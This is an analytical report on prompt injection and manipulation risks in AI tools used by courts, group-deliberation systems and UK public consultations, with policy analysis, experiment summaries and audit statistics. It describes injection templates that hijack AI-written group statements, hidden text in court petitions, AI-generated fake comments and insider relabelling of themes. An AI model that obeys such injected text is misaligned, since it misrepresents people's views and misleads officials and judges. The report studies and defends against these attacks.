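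The inventory needs similar additions. In December 2025, CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) reported the results of a mapping of AI projects that drew on 51 courts. The note proposes that Sinapses also record how exposed each tool is to attack, including whether it reads outside documents, whether it separates suspicious text and which attacks it has been tested against. This would help because courts share software, so a weakness found in one court could affect many others. The resolution requires CNJ to publish a plain description and risk level for each tool, but the new security details would be better kept internal, since a public list of unprotected tools would mainly help attackers.

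Resolution 615 is weakest on the tools most exposed to hidden text. It requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs where technically possible, partly to identify malicious use. But its annex classes document summarising as low risk if a person supervises it, and drafting help as low risk if the judge supervises and finalises the text. For these tools, the resolution requires the system to record that AI was used, which would not show investigators what the model had read. The technical note recommends the fuller logs, but a court can decline to keep them.

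The resolution also lets judges subscribe to a commercial AI tool if their court offers none made for the judiciary, provided they take training, tell the court and don't use it for sealed documents or high-risk tasks. If a judge uploads an ordinary petition to a commercial tool, the petition doesn't go through the extraction checks in the council's design, unless the company provides something similar.

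Brazil has no count of attempted attacks, and the incident rules may not produce one either. Courts must report adverse events to the judiciary's national AI committee within 72 hours of identifying them. The resolution defines these events as incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or the provision of services. Read literally, this definition excludes an injection that the software caught and set aside.

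Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino argue in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* that failure to detect an injection already violates Resolution 615. The resolution contains no express duty to look for hidden text, so their argument has to rest on broader duties, such as the duty to set up internal processes that keep AI systems secure. A court that ignored the problem after June 2026 would find that argument harder to rebut, since the council has now warned it about the danger.

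The longer-term plan is Proseg-IA, a proposed national programme for securing court AI against attackers. It would include a survey of vulnerabilities, a procedure for responding to incidents, and a standard method for adversarial audits, in which testers attack a tool to find its weaknesses. The resolution already requires the national AI committee to establish an audit protocol, so Proseg-IA would partly fulfil an existing duty. The council endorsed the programme but chose to phase it in, fearing that courts pressed to do everything at once would comply only on paper. It assigns the more complex work, where suitable, to a judicial cybersecurity project it runs with the United Nations Development Programme.

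The first level consists mainly of documentation, supervision, logs and basic output controls. Safe extraction and the separation of hidden text come at the next level, and attack testing at the most advanced. A court could therefore complete the first level and still pass the white sentence on page 12 straight to its model. Separating hidden text is the most direct defence against the attacks Brazilian courts have seen, so it would make sense to start with it for any tool that reads petitions.

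### Which tools European law counts as high-risk

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The Act imposes legal duties on the providers who develop systems for these uses and on the organisations that use them. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts.

The European Commission explains how it reads that definition in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. They still show how regulators are likely to think.

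Brazilian and European rules differ most on human supervision. Brazil's Resolution 615 treats summarising as low risk partly because a human supervises it. Under the Commission's draft, adding a human supervisor does not by itself lower the risk class, because the class depends on the tool's intended purpose.

| Tool | Brazil's Resolution 615 | Commission's draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a filing and identifies the legal issues | Low risk for summarising, if a person supervises | Probably high-risk |
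| Drafts a ruling | Low risk if it only supports a judge who supervises and finalises the text; high if it reaches its own conclusion on how the law applies | High-risk |
| Finds precedents | Low risk if it does not replace human assessment | High-risk if it chooses them by analysing the facts of the case; otherwise an ordinary search tool |
| Transcribes a hearing | Low risk, with human review | Not high-risk |

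The European approach suits this threat better. The Brazilian council itself explains that a supervisor who sees only a slanted summary may miss the problem. Supervision is therefore a poor reason to relax the other safeguards.

The Act allows exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The Commission suggests that a tool which only extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases could qualify. This could leave a gap, because a hidden sentence can distort the extraction. The Commission's draft partly closes the gap by assessing connected components together, so the whole system counts as high-risk if the extracted facts feed another component that suggests text for the judgment.

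Point 8(a) does not cover tools that lawyers use for their own clients. If the Parauapebas instruction was aimed at the employer's lawyer, as its wording suggests, the European rules on court AI would not have covered the lawyer's tool.

For elections, point 8(b) covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" (quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*) or for influencing how people vote. A longer analysis by the same network, which supports democracy abroad, explains that under the draft guidelines the provider must specifically intend the system to affect voters' choices or turnout, and people must be directly exposed to its output (European Partnership for Democracy, 2026). A campaign chatbot that tries to win votes would qualify, but software that plans leaflet routes would not, because voters never see its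 output.

An election office's chatbot that only answers questions about polling places would probably fall outside the classification too, since its provider intends it to inform people. The classification depends on the provider's intended use, so an attacker's intentions do not change it. This is a security weakness, because an attacker could make the chatbot give some voters the wrong date, which could affect turnout just as a campaign tool might.

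### What Article 15 demands, and when

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as manipulation of the training data (data poisoning), poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

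The article does not mention prompt injection by name, but its general wording fits a hidden sentence in a petition well, since a litigant is allowed to file documents but not to steer the court's software. The fit is less certain for a document planted in a collection that a tool searches to answer questions, because that collection is not training data. The general duty would probably still apply. The Brazilian council expressly addresses this case and recommends checking the origin and integrity of such collections.

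Article 15 also leaves the choice of method to the provider. It does not require anything as specific as keeping the colour of extracted text, and a provider could argue that some other measure was appropriate. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late. Lawmakers gave this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules when they adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in July.

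The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original Act provided. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A court that introduces a drafting assistant in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 15 applied.

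## An experiment in which one participant hijacks an AI-written group statement

Researchers have built AI tools that write statements on behalf of small groups to help them find common ground on political questions. An attacker who manipulates such a tool can misrepresent what other people think. One team tested what happens when a member of the group submits an instruction to the AI instead of an opinion. In its simulations, a single such submission often reversed the position that the statement attributed to the whole group. The team used recorded opinions and small models, so the attacks misled no real group.

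### How the AI drafts a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words on average, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground. Members ranked the drafts, privately wrote critiques of the winner, and ranked revised statements.

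The system contains two language models. One proposes many candidate statements, and the other uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. A ranked-choice voting method combines these predictions to simulate an election before any human votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

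Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, not professional mediators. Groups were less divided after using the system, but people who only exchanged opinions were not.

That effect on people's views would make a false statement more harmful, because members might move towards a position they wrongly believe the group shares. Tessler and colleagues recognised that the method needs participants to contribute in good faith.

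### One opinion replaced

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis from Toulouse, tests the method without that assumption in its chapter on attacks, which is based on joint work with Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo. The researchers took the opinions that people had written on 62 policy questions for the UK experiment and had seven small language models, including Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, write group statements from them. They then replaced one person's opinion with an injected text, had the same models write new statements, and compared these with the originals.

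The injected texts were templates with a blank for the policy. Some directly ordered the model to promote the policy, and some told it to insist that no agreement was possible. Others used emotional appeals, made-up statistics, or false endorsements from experts. Half of the attacks put a fake finished statement before the new instruction, so that the model might treat its original task as complete.

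To measure the attack's effect, the team trained a small classifier to label each opinion and each group statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. A group's expected stance was agreement if at least half of its members agreed and fewer than half disagreed. The reverse applied for disagreement, and all other groups counted as ambiguous. The team kept only the cases in which the original statement matched the group's expected stance, which left 35,521 pairs of statements, one written without the attack and one with it.

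The misalignment rate is the share of these pairs in which adding the injected text changes the statement's stance. Suppose three people in a group oppose Scottish independence and two support it, and the AI writes a statement opposing it, in line with the majority. One of the supporters then submits text ordering the AI to argue for independence, and the new statement supports it. This pair counts as misaligned. It would also count if the new statement called the group undecided.

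In this example, the balance of real opinion stays the same because the attacker already supported independence. In the experiment, too, supportive attacks appear to have replaced opinions that were already supportive.

### Which statements changed

Attacks supporting a proposal moved 79.2 percent of the ambiguous statements and 58 percent of the opposing statements to agreement. Attacks against a proposal were less effective, moving 49.2 percent of ambiguous statements and 35.3 percent of supportive ones to disagreement. Gudiño-Rosero does not explain the gap. The wording may have contributed. The templates endorse a policy, and the published example of an attack against a proposal endorses the opposite policy, but many questions have no natural opposite.

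Ambiguous statements were more vulnerable than the others in all seven models. Gudiño-Rosero attributes this to the group being closely divided, which gives the model a weaker majority to base its statement on. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use these tools on contested questions, where groups most need help finding common ground.

Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed the most statements, while emotional appeals, false authorities and invented statistics changed fewer. Even the emotional texts ended by demanding a particular group statement, so the experiment compares ways of presenting an instruction and can't show how much an emotional story alone would influence a model. The success of the "no agreement" texts matters because an attacker who wants to keep things as they are doesn't need the group's support, since a statement that reports deadlock may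 be enough to stop a proposal.

An earlier version of the study, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025), used three models and also found that evenly divided groups and instruction-like texts carried the most risk.

In both versions, the attacks worked better for some political positions than for others. For the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero had a language model infer from the 2024 manifestos of 15 UK parties whether each party supported each proposal. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, changed more statements than attacks favouring those of left-wing parties, such as the Scottish National Party and Sinn Féin.

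This does not establish that the models lean to the right, because attacks toward the left would have had fewer statements left to change if most groups already held the left-wing position. The party labels are also rough. They classify the Conservatives as wanting the government to pay for health care and education but opposing free health care for all citizens.

### A defence in layers

Gudiño-Rosero tested a defence on one of the seven models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, adding one layer at a time.

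| Defence in place | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes injected texts | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The model is also trained to tally the stances before writing | 20.2% |

The detector was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a model from OpenAI that labels text according to a written policy. The experiment's policy barred participants from mentioning the AI or telling it what to do, but allowed strong political language and weak arguments. The detector flagged 99.3 percent of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions. Software then replaced each flagged text with a note that the opinion had been deleted.

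The next layer gives the model that writes the statement a summary of each participant's opinion instead of their own words. The classifier supplies the person's stance, and another language model lists their reasons as bullet points. An order hidden in an opinion is less likely to survive this conversion, but some nuance may also be lost, and the model that writes the bullet points may invent reasons the person never gave.

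For the last layer, the team trained the drafting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for using the required format, staying close in meaning to the statement written without an attack, and matching the majority. The model learned to list every member's stance and add them up before writing the statement.

Other defences were less effective. Training methods designed to resist prompt injection reduced the rate to 46 or 47 percent, about as much as the detector alone. Giving the model a calculator for the tally, without training it, reduced the rate to 29.6 percent.

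### Why removing the injected texts helped so little

The detector removed nearly all of the injected texts, but 47.7 percent of the pairs still counted as misaligned. The few texts it missed can account for less than one percentage point of that, so something other than the attack must have caused almost all of the remaining failures.

The most likely cause is that these models are bad at working out what the majority thinks. With no attack, 63.1 percent of the statements from LLaMA 3.1 8B failed to match the majority rule, as did 59.9 percent from Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, and 56.0 percent from GPT-4.1 Nano. The team excluded these failures by keeping only pairs in which the original statement was right. But a model that is right in little more than a third of cases is probably right by luck in some of them, and almost any change to the input, including deleting an opinion, could bring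 the errors back.

Gudiño-Rosero reports no control that replaced one opinion with something harmless, such as a remark about the weather, so it is unclear how much of the original 57.9 percent came from the attack and how much from a model that gives unstable answers anyway. Another good control would have been an honest but forceful opinion, to separate the effect of an instruction from that of a strong argument.

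The attacks had some effect, because the statements moved in the direction the attacker chose. Under supportive attacks, 79.2 percent of ambiguous statements moved to agreement. Under critical attacks, 49.2 percent moved to disagreement, so at most 50.8 percent can have moved to agreement. Random errors would not produce a difference of at least 28 percentage points.

Deleting an attacker's text also deletes the attacker's vote. Suppose a group has two supporters, two opponents and one person who is unsure, which the majority rule treats as ambiguous. If one opponent submits an injected text and the detector deletes it, two of the remaining four people are in favour and only one is against, so the expected stance becomes agreement. Gudiño-Rosero recalculated the majorities without the deleted person to allow for this. Even so, with the full defence in place, 21.1 percent of ambiguous statements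 moved to agreement under attacks that argued for disagreement. The loss of an opponent's vote explains this shift better than the model following the attacker's text does.

Together, the three layers reduced the misalignment rate by 37.7 percentage points, 21.4 of which came from training the model to tally stances. Some of this gain is real protection, since a model that has just counted three opponents is less likely to follow an instruction to write in favour. But much of it probably comes from correcting ordinary mistakes. That is useful even without attacks, but it means the reduction may overstate how well the defence works against attackers.

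### The cost when nobody attacks

The full defence changed the stance of about 15 percent of statements even when there was no attack, which Gudiño-Rosero treats as a drawback. A few of these changes could be improvements, because the undefended model often misses the majority's view, but an organiser couldn't easily tell which ones.

If attacks were rare, the defence would alter far more statements than it protected. Among 1,000 groups of which 10 contained an attacker, attacks would change about six statements without the defence and about two with it. The defence would also alter about 149 of the 990 statements from groups without an attacker (0.15 × 990). If every change were equally harmful, the full defence would do more good than harm only if more than a quarter of groups contained an attacker.

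An organiser could largely avoid this drawback by running the detector on every group and using the other layers only when it raises an alert. The detector flagged no genuine opinions in the experiment, so groups without an attacker would rarely be affected.

This plan depends on the detector continuing to catch attacks, but the injected texts were easy to recognise. They came from fixed templates, many containing an explicit order for the model to forget its instructions, and nobody rewrote them after seeing what the detector caught. Gudiño-Rosero expects attackers to study any published detector and write texts that evade it. Injection filters in courts are limited by the same weakness. A participant could also invent a statistic without mentioning the AI or the group statement, which the policy allows but which might still distort the result.

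Every simulated attack also involved only one attacker. Two attackers working together in a group of five would control 40 percent of the text. If the detector deleted both contributions, the statement would be based on only three opinions.

### Whether the majority is the right standard

With no attack present, the Habermas Machine's statements failed to match the majority rule in 56.2 percent of cases. This is surprising because people liked the system's statements, and it suggests that the majority rule is a poor measure of whether they serve their purpose.

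Suppose three members oppose votes at 16 because teenagers learn too little about politics, and two are in favour. All five might endorse a statement that schools should teach more about politics before Parliament reconsiders the voting age. The classifier would probably label that statement ambiguous, and the majority rule would count it as a failure because three of the five disagreed with the proposal. A model trained to follow the majority would be more likely to write that the group opposes votes at 16. This approach is harder to manipulate, but its statements are closer to a majority vote with reasons than to a position the whole group shares.

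Some critics also object to common ground as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. A statement that set out the disagreement fairly might therefore serve the group better, and researchers would have to measure an attack on it by which arguments disappeared from the statement.

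The misalignment rate does not measure that kind of damage. If an injected text removed the opponents' best argument but left the statement opposed to the proposal, the pair would count as unaffected. The classifier also adds some uncertainty, because its 98 percent accuracy was measured on 600 individual opinions, and group statements tend to be more balanced, which may make them harder to label.

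### Whether better systems would resist

Gudiño-Rosero's team gave the opinions to ordinary models in a single prompt and did not attack the Habermas Machine. The Habermas Machine's simulated election might limit what one attacker can do. A model predicts each member's ranking using that member's own opinion, so injected text should distort only the attacker's predicted ranking. The predictions for the other four members would still count against a statement they would dislike.

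That protection fails if the injected text has already influenced every candidate, because any statement that wins the election will be a bad one. The human members would face the same problem when they rank the drafts afterwards. Their critiques could help correct a false statement, but the critique round also gives the attacker another chance to submit text. Tessler and colleagues found that the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after processing the critiques, which might make an attacker's critique especially influential.

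Larger and newer models may be better at ignoring crude orders, as ChatGPT apparently was with the Connecticut motion, but the ability to reason before answering does not guarantee this. *Weakest Link in the Chain* compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models across many kinds of prompt attack. The attacks succeeded 42.5 percent of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5 percent against the others, and some types worked much better against the reasoning models. The large gain in the Toulouse experiment came from training a model to perform one particular count, a much narrower skill than general reasoning.

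More capable models can also distort a group's views even when nobody attacks them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. So if a minority's argument is missing from a summary, the organiser can't assume that someone tampered with the tool.

Defences that work against other attacks may also do less to prevent false summaries. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, a study of AI assistants for local government, found that how well defences worked depended on the attacker's aim. It attributes falsified summaries to a gap in provenance, meaning that the defences did not track where the content came from. For a group statement, this suggests linking each claim to the members who made it.

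### What a deliberation platform could check

In the UK procedure, members write their opinions privately, so nobody else in the group would see an injected text. This privacy also makes a false group statement harder to recognise. An opponent of Scottish independence who reads that the group supports it can't tell whether the AI has failed or the other four members support it. Each of the three opponents in the earlier example could conclude that they were in the minority.

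Existing online platforms have features that would help with this, though their designers had other problems in mind. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes platforms such as Pol.is and Decidim, whose design choices include limiting how often people can comment and showing how opinions are distributed. Comment limits stop a few people from dominating a discussion but would not stop an attacker who needs only one text. Showing the distribution of opinion would be more useful, because members could see that three of them had opposed a proposal the statement says they support.

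Organisers could get a reliable distribution of opinions by asking each member to tick "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" when they submit their opinion. Ordinary software could then count the answers, so a language model wouldn't have to infer them. An attacker could still tick a box, but would get only one vote. The count should appear beside the statement as a check, so the AI can still look for common ground that doesn't follow the majority.

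Asking another AI to judge whether the statement is fair would be a weaker check. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models' ratings of summaries never had a correlation above 0.4 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model trained for the task reached about 0.48.

If the count and the statement conflict, someone should read the original opinions. Five opinions of 65 words each take about two minutes to read, and an injected instruction would be obvious. The organiser could then remove it and produce a new statement, if the platform had kept the originals. Members who had already changed their minds after reading the false statement would also need to hear what had happened. Reading every opinion is practical for a group of five, but not for a consultation with thousands of responses.

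## Public consultations sorted by AI: fake comments and altered counts

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* by Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025). Their team, the government's Incubator for AI, has built Consult, a tool that sorts the responses into themes and counts how often each theme comes up. By September 2026 the team was testing it on a few live consultations and planned to offer it more widely in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

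An attacker can distort the result by submitting fake comments, which the tool then sorts correctly, or by altering how the tool sorts the comments. Officials can look for fake comments by confirming the authors' identities, and for wrong labels by reading a sample of comments, but neither check detects the other attack.

### How Consult sorts responses

DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o sorts answers to public consultations. Suppose a department asks whether to restrict advertising of unhealthy food. The model first adds background to the question, then labels each written answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It lists the topics it finds in batches of answers, merges the duplicates and rewords the remaining topics neutrally, which might produce "freedom of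 choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Finally, it assigns each answer to any topics that fit.

Before that final step, officials review the themes and can merge, split, reword or add to them. Scottish officials who used Consult for a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures split one theme about all legally protected characteristics into a theme for each. They found this stage slow and mentally demanding. After the tool has sorted the responses, officials can check where it put each one and correct it. The Scottish reviewers checked every response. They told Makinson and colleagues that they would rather not have to, but were uneasy about having no human checks.

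Consult's rigid output gives some protection against prompt injection, as does the fixed format that Brazil's council recommends for courts, because the model returns only theme assignments and its reasons in the final step. But the model reads many comments together when it looks for topics, so an instruction hidden in one comment might change the list of topics for the whole batch, much as a single injected text changed the statements written for small groups. Merging the lists from many batches would probably dilute the effect. DSIT's list of risks includes bias, opaque reasoning and unfamiliar jargon, but not comments written to mislead the tool.

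### What the evaluations measured

The incubator has compared Consult's labels with those of human reviewers on several live consultations. Its main measure is the F1 score, which for a single response is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of themes that both Consult and the reviewer assigned, FP the number that only Consult assigned, and FN the number that only the reviewer assigned. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The incubator then averages the scores across responses.

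The table gives results for three consultations. The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The benefits figures come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a later report with the same short title as the Scottish one.

| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers | Reviewers compared with each other |
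|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Review of the water sector | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits and employment support | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Consult's answers appear to match people's answers more often than people's answers match each other, but the set-up of the benefits evaluation made that result likely. The 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses, and each reviewer started from boxes that Consult had already ticked. If a reviewer changed nothing, Consult got a perfect score, but when the incubator compared two reviewers, a change by either one could make their answers differ.

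People also tend to accept an answer already on the screen, and the median check took 19 seconds. A reviewer who misses a plausible mistake would probably miss a plausible forgery too. Blind checking avoids this tendency because the reviewer labels a response before seeing the tool's answer. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute tested their consultation tool with both blind and non-blind checking.

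The benefits evaluation also included responses from an outside campaign website, and the scores on these were erratic. In a round with two reviewers per response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86, a jump that Incubator for AI doesn't explain. Neither this evaluation nor the Scottish one tested comments written to deceive the tool, so the scores only measure how it handles ordinary responses.

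### Fake comments, sorted correctly

The largest known case of fake comments predates today's language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, consulted on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal funded by broadband companies. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, and the firms fabricated people's consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. A college student used software to submit another 7.7 million comments, supporting net neutrality, under invented names.

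Britain had a smaller case in late 2023, when the health department consulted on smoking and youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 (76 percent) as the work of bots, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises a later study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, which found that almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. With the bots included, 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6 percent of valid respondents supported them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

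These bots were easy to catch because they submitted data that didn't fit the path a person takes through the online form, and many sent identical answers in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The department refused to give the researchers the technical data behind its classification, so they couldn't verify it. The classification is probably right, though, because 90,833 of the responses answered only three questions, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for that. The researchers couldn't tell who sent the bot responses. The study doesn't identify the technology behind the bots, although press reports called them AI.

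None of the bots wrote free text, so a tool like Consult would have had nothing from them to sort. The false answers would have distorted the tick-box totals, which ordinary software counts. A similar campaign today could use a language model to write 90,000 different objections. Consult would group them under the right themes and show those themes as very common. Maani told the Guardian that future campaigns may become harder to catch.

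The Southern California case is more recent and much less clear. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, according to Canary Media. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have added fees starting at $100 for gas furnaces and $50 for gas water heaters. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules to CiviClick, which sells AI-powered advocacy software. Agenda items normally get no more than a handful of comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who paid for it.

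Little has been proven about whether the supposed senders consented. The agency's cybersecurity staff wrote to a small number of them, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Even with a random sample of five, the share of comments sent without consent could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. These five also chose to reply, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion.

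It later told Planning Magazine that it found the emails suspect after reviewing their language patterns and metadata. Those signs are better evidence of mass production than of forgery, because a real supporter who used software to write a letter would leave similar patterns. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign behind the emails had approached more than half a million people in the region. In February 2026 campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. CleanTechnica (2026) reported then that it was still unknown who the funder was, how many identities had been used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law.

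The headline's claim that the comments swayed the vote is plausible but unproven. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink pointed out that almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

A large number of similar comments isn't in itself a sign of fraud. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reported that Britain's review of the water sector received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through campaigns by four organisations, including Surfers Against Sewage. Only 1,605 came through the official online form. The commission named the campaigns and gave the number of responses from each. It merged campaign answers with the others where the questions matched, noted where this had greatly increased the numbers, and described the remaining campaign answers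 separately. Readers can therefore see how much of the total came from organised groups. This kind of reporting wouldn't expose a campaign that hid its origin by submitting fake comments through the ordinary form.

### Real comments, altered sorting

An attacker who wants to alter the sorting needs either access to the tool or a comment that manipulates the model. The incubator's staff, or anyone who took over one of their accounts, could change the instructions for each step. DSIT reports that all staff have security clearance and that only approved government networks can connect. Those measures make it harder for outsiders to break in but do much less to stop an insider. The code is open source, so outsiders can look for flaws in it, but publishing it doesn't prove that the same version sorted a particular set of responses.

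Suppose a department consults on a new toll road and receives 50,000 responses, 12,000 of which mention air pollution. An insider who wants the road could make the AI tool label half of those 12,000 as "general environmental concerns". Air pollution might then fall from second to sixth in the ranking of themes. That drop may be enough to change what the department is advised to do, since Makinson and colleagues call theme rankings "the key driver of policy recommendations".

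A drop of four places might not arouse suspicion either. In the Scottish evaluation, four of the six questions had a theme that moved by four or five places when reviewers corrected Consult's ordinary errors, though most themes moved by one place or less.

The theme list is an even better target because the attacker has to change it only once. If air pollution has no theme of its own, every response about it will go into a broader category, and each label will look reasonable. The gap may not show in the tool's output. In the Scottish consultation, Consult used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times, partly for points the list had missed. Reviewers later found most of those points on the tool's original, longer list. Comparing the final themes with that list would help reveal such gaps, provided the attacker hadn't altered both.

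### Software independence

Election specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a voting machine can also produce a wrong count that looks normal. In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a test called software independence. A voting system passes if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software can still contain errors or malicious code, as long as evidence it cannot alter would reveal a wrong result. This evidence is usually a paper ballot that the voter has seen.

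Officials can use a risk-limiting audit, a method the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, to decide how many paper ballots to check. They first set a risk limit, perhaps 5 percent, which is the largest chance they will accept of letting a wrong result stand. They then draw ballots at random and, in one common version, compare each with the machine's record of it. If the ballots match the records well enough, they stop. Otherwise they keep drawing, and if necessary count every ballot by hand. Colorado began using these audits statewide in 2017.

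The original comments in a consultation can serve the same purpose as paper ballots in an election. A department would save a copy of every comment before the tool processes it, somewhere the tool's operators can't change it. It would then lock the tool's results before anyone chose the sample of comments to check, because an attacker who knew which comments were in the sample could avoid altering the results for those. Colorado officials roll dice in public to start their random selection of ballots, and a department could do the same for comments.

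The sample should come from the saved originals, not the tool's output, because the output would leave out any comments the tool had dropped. People should also label the sampled comments before they see the tool's labels.

### How many responses to check by hand

If someone has altered a fraction f of the items, a randomly chosen item is unaltered with probability 1 − f. A random sample of n items therefore misses every alteration with probability

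(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of items are altered, the chance that a random sample of 299 contains none of them is just below 5 percent (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Checking 299 items by hand therefore gives 95 percent confidence of catching at least one alteration. The total number of items hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 is enough for 50,000 responses or for five million.

The same calculation applies to elections. Switching one ballot from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two votes, so to create a false lead of 2 percent, the software must have misrecorded at least 1 percent of the ballots. Checking 299 ballots at random would probably find at least one of these errors. Real audits use more refined formulas so that one harmless error doesn't trigger a full count.

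| Responses altered, out of 50,000 | Random sample for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29 |
| 500 | 299 |
| 50 | About 2,900 |
| 1 | 47,500 |

In the last row, only one response is altered, so a sample of n responses contains it with probability n/50,000. A 95 percent chance of including it therefore requires a sample of 47,500. At 19 seconds each, checking 299 responses would take about an hour and a half, and checking 47,500 would take about 250 hours. Both are rough estimates and probably too low, because blind labelling is slower than correcting boxes that the tool has ticked.

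Sampling is therefore good at protecting totals but likely to miss changes to individual cases. In the toll road example, the insider changed the labels on 6,000 responses, or 12 percent, and a sample of 29 would probably include at least one of them. If the insider had instead hidden a single response, from an engineer who had found a mistake in the design of a bridge, officials would almost certainly have missed it unless they read nearly everything. Sampling is also a poor safeguard for tools that sort benefit claims or planning applications, because each item is somebody's case. The people affected need a way to see how the tool has treated their case and to challenge it.

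The water commission partly addressed this problem by having its policy experts read each long submission from regulators, water companies and environmental groups. This protects organisations better than it protects a member of the public who makes an important point in two paragraphs.

The incubator already has a check that resembles an audit. After the benefits consultation closed, a reviewer assessed Consult's labels on 200 responses to each question to find out whether the themes, which officials had settled before the closing date, still fitted the later responses. If 1 percent of responses have been altered, a sample of 200 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). This could become a reasonable security check with little extra work if the reviewer labelled the responses without seeing Consult's labels and the tool's operators didn't control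 the sample.

### Why comments are harder to audit than ballots

The formula assumes that a reviewer who reads an altered item will recognise it. That is usually true of ballots, where the mark is next to one name or another, but much less true of themes, because honest people disagree about them. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers changed Consult's labels on 27 percent of responses, which would mean about 81 changes in a sample of 299 without any attack. An attacker who altered 1 percent of the labels would add about three more, and nobody would notice.

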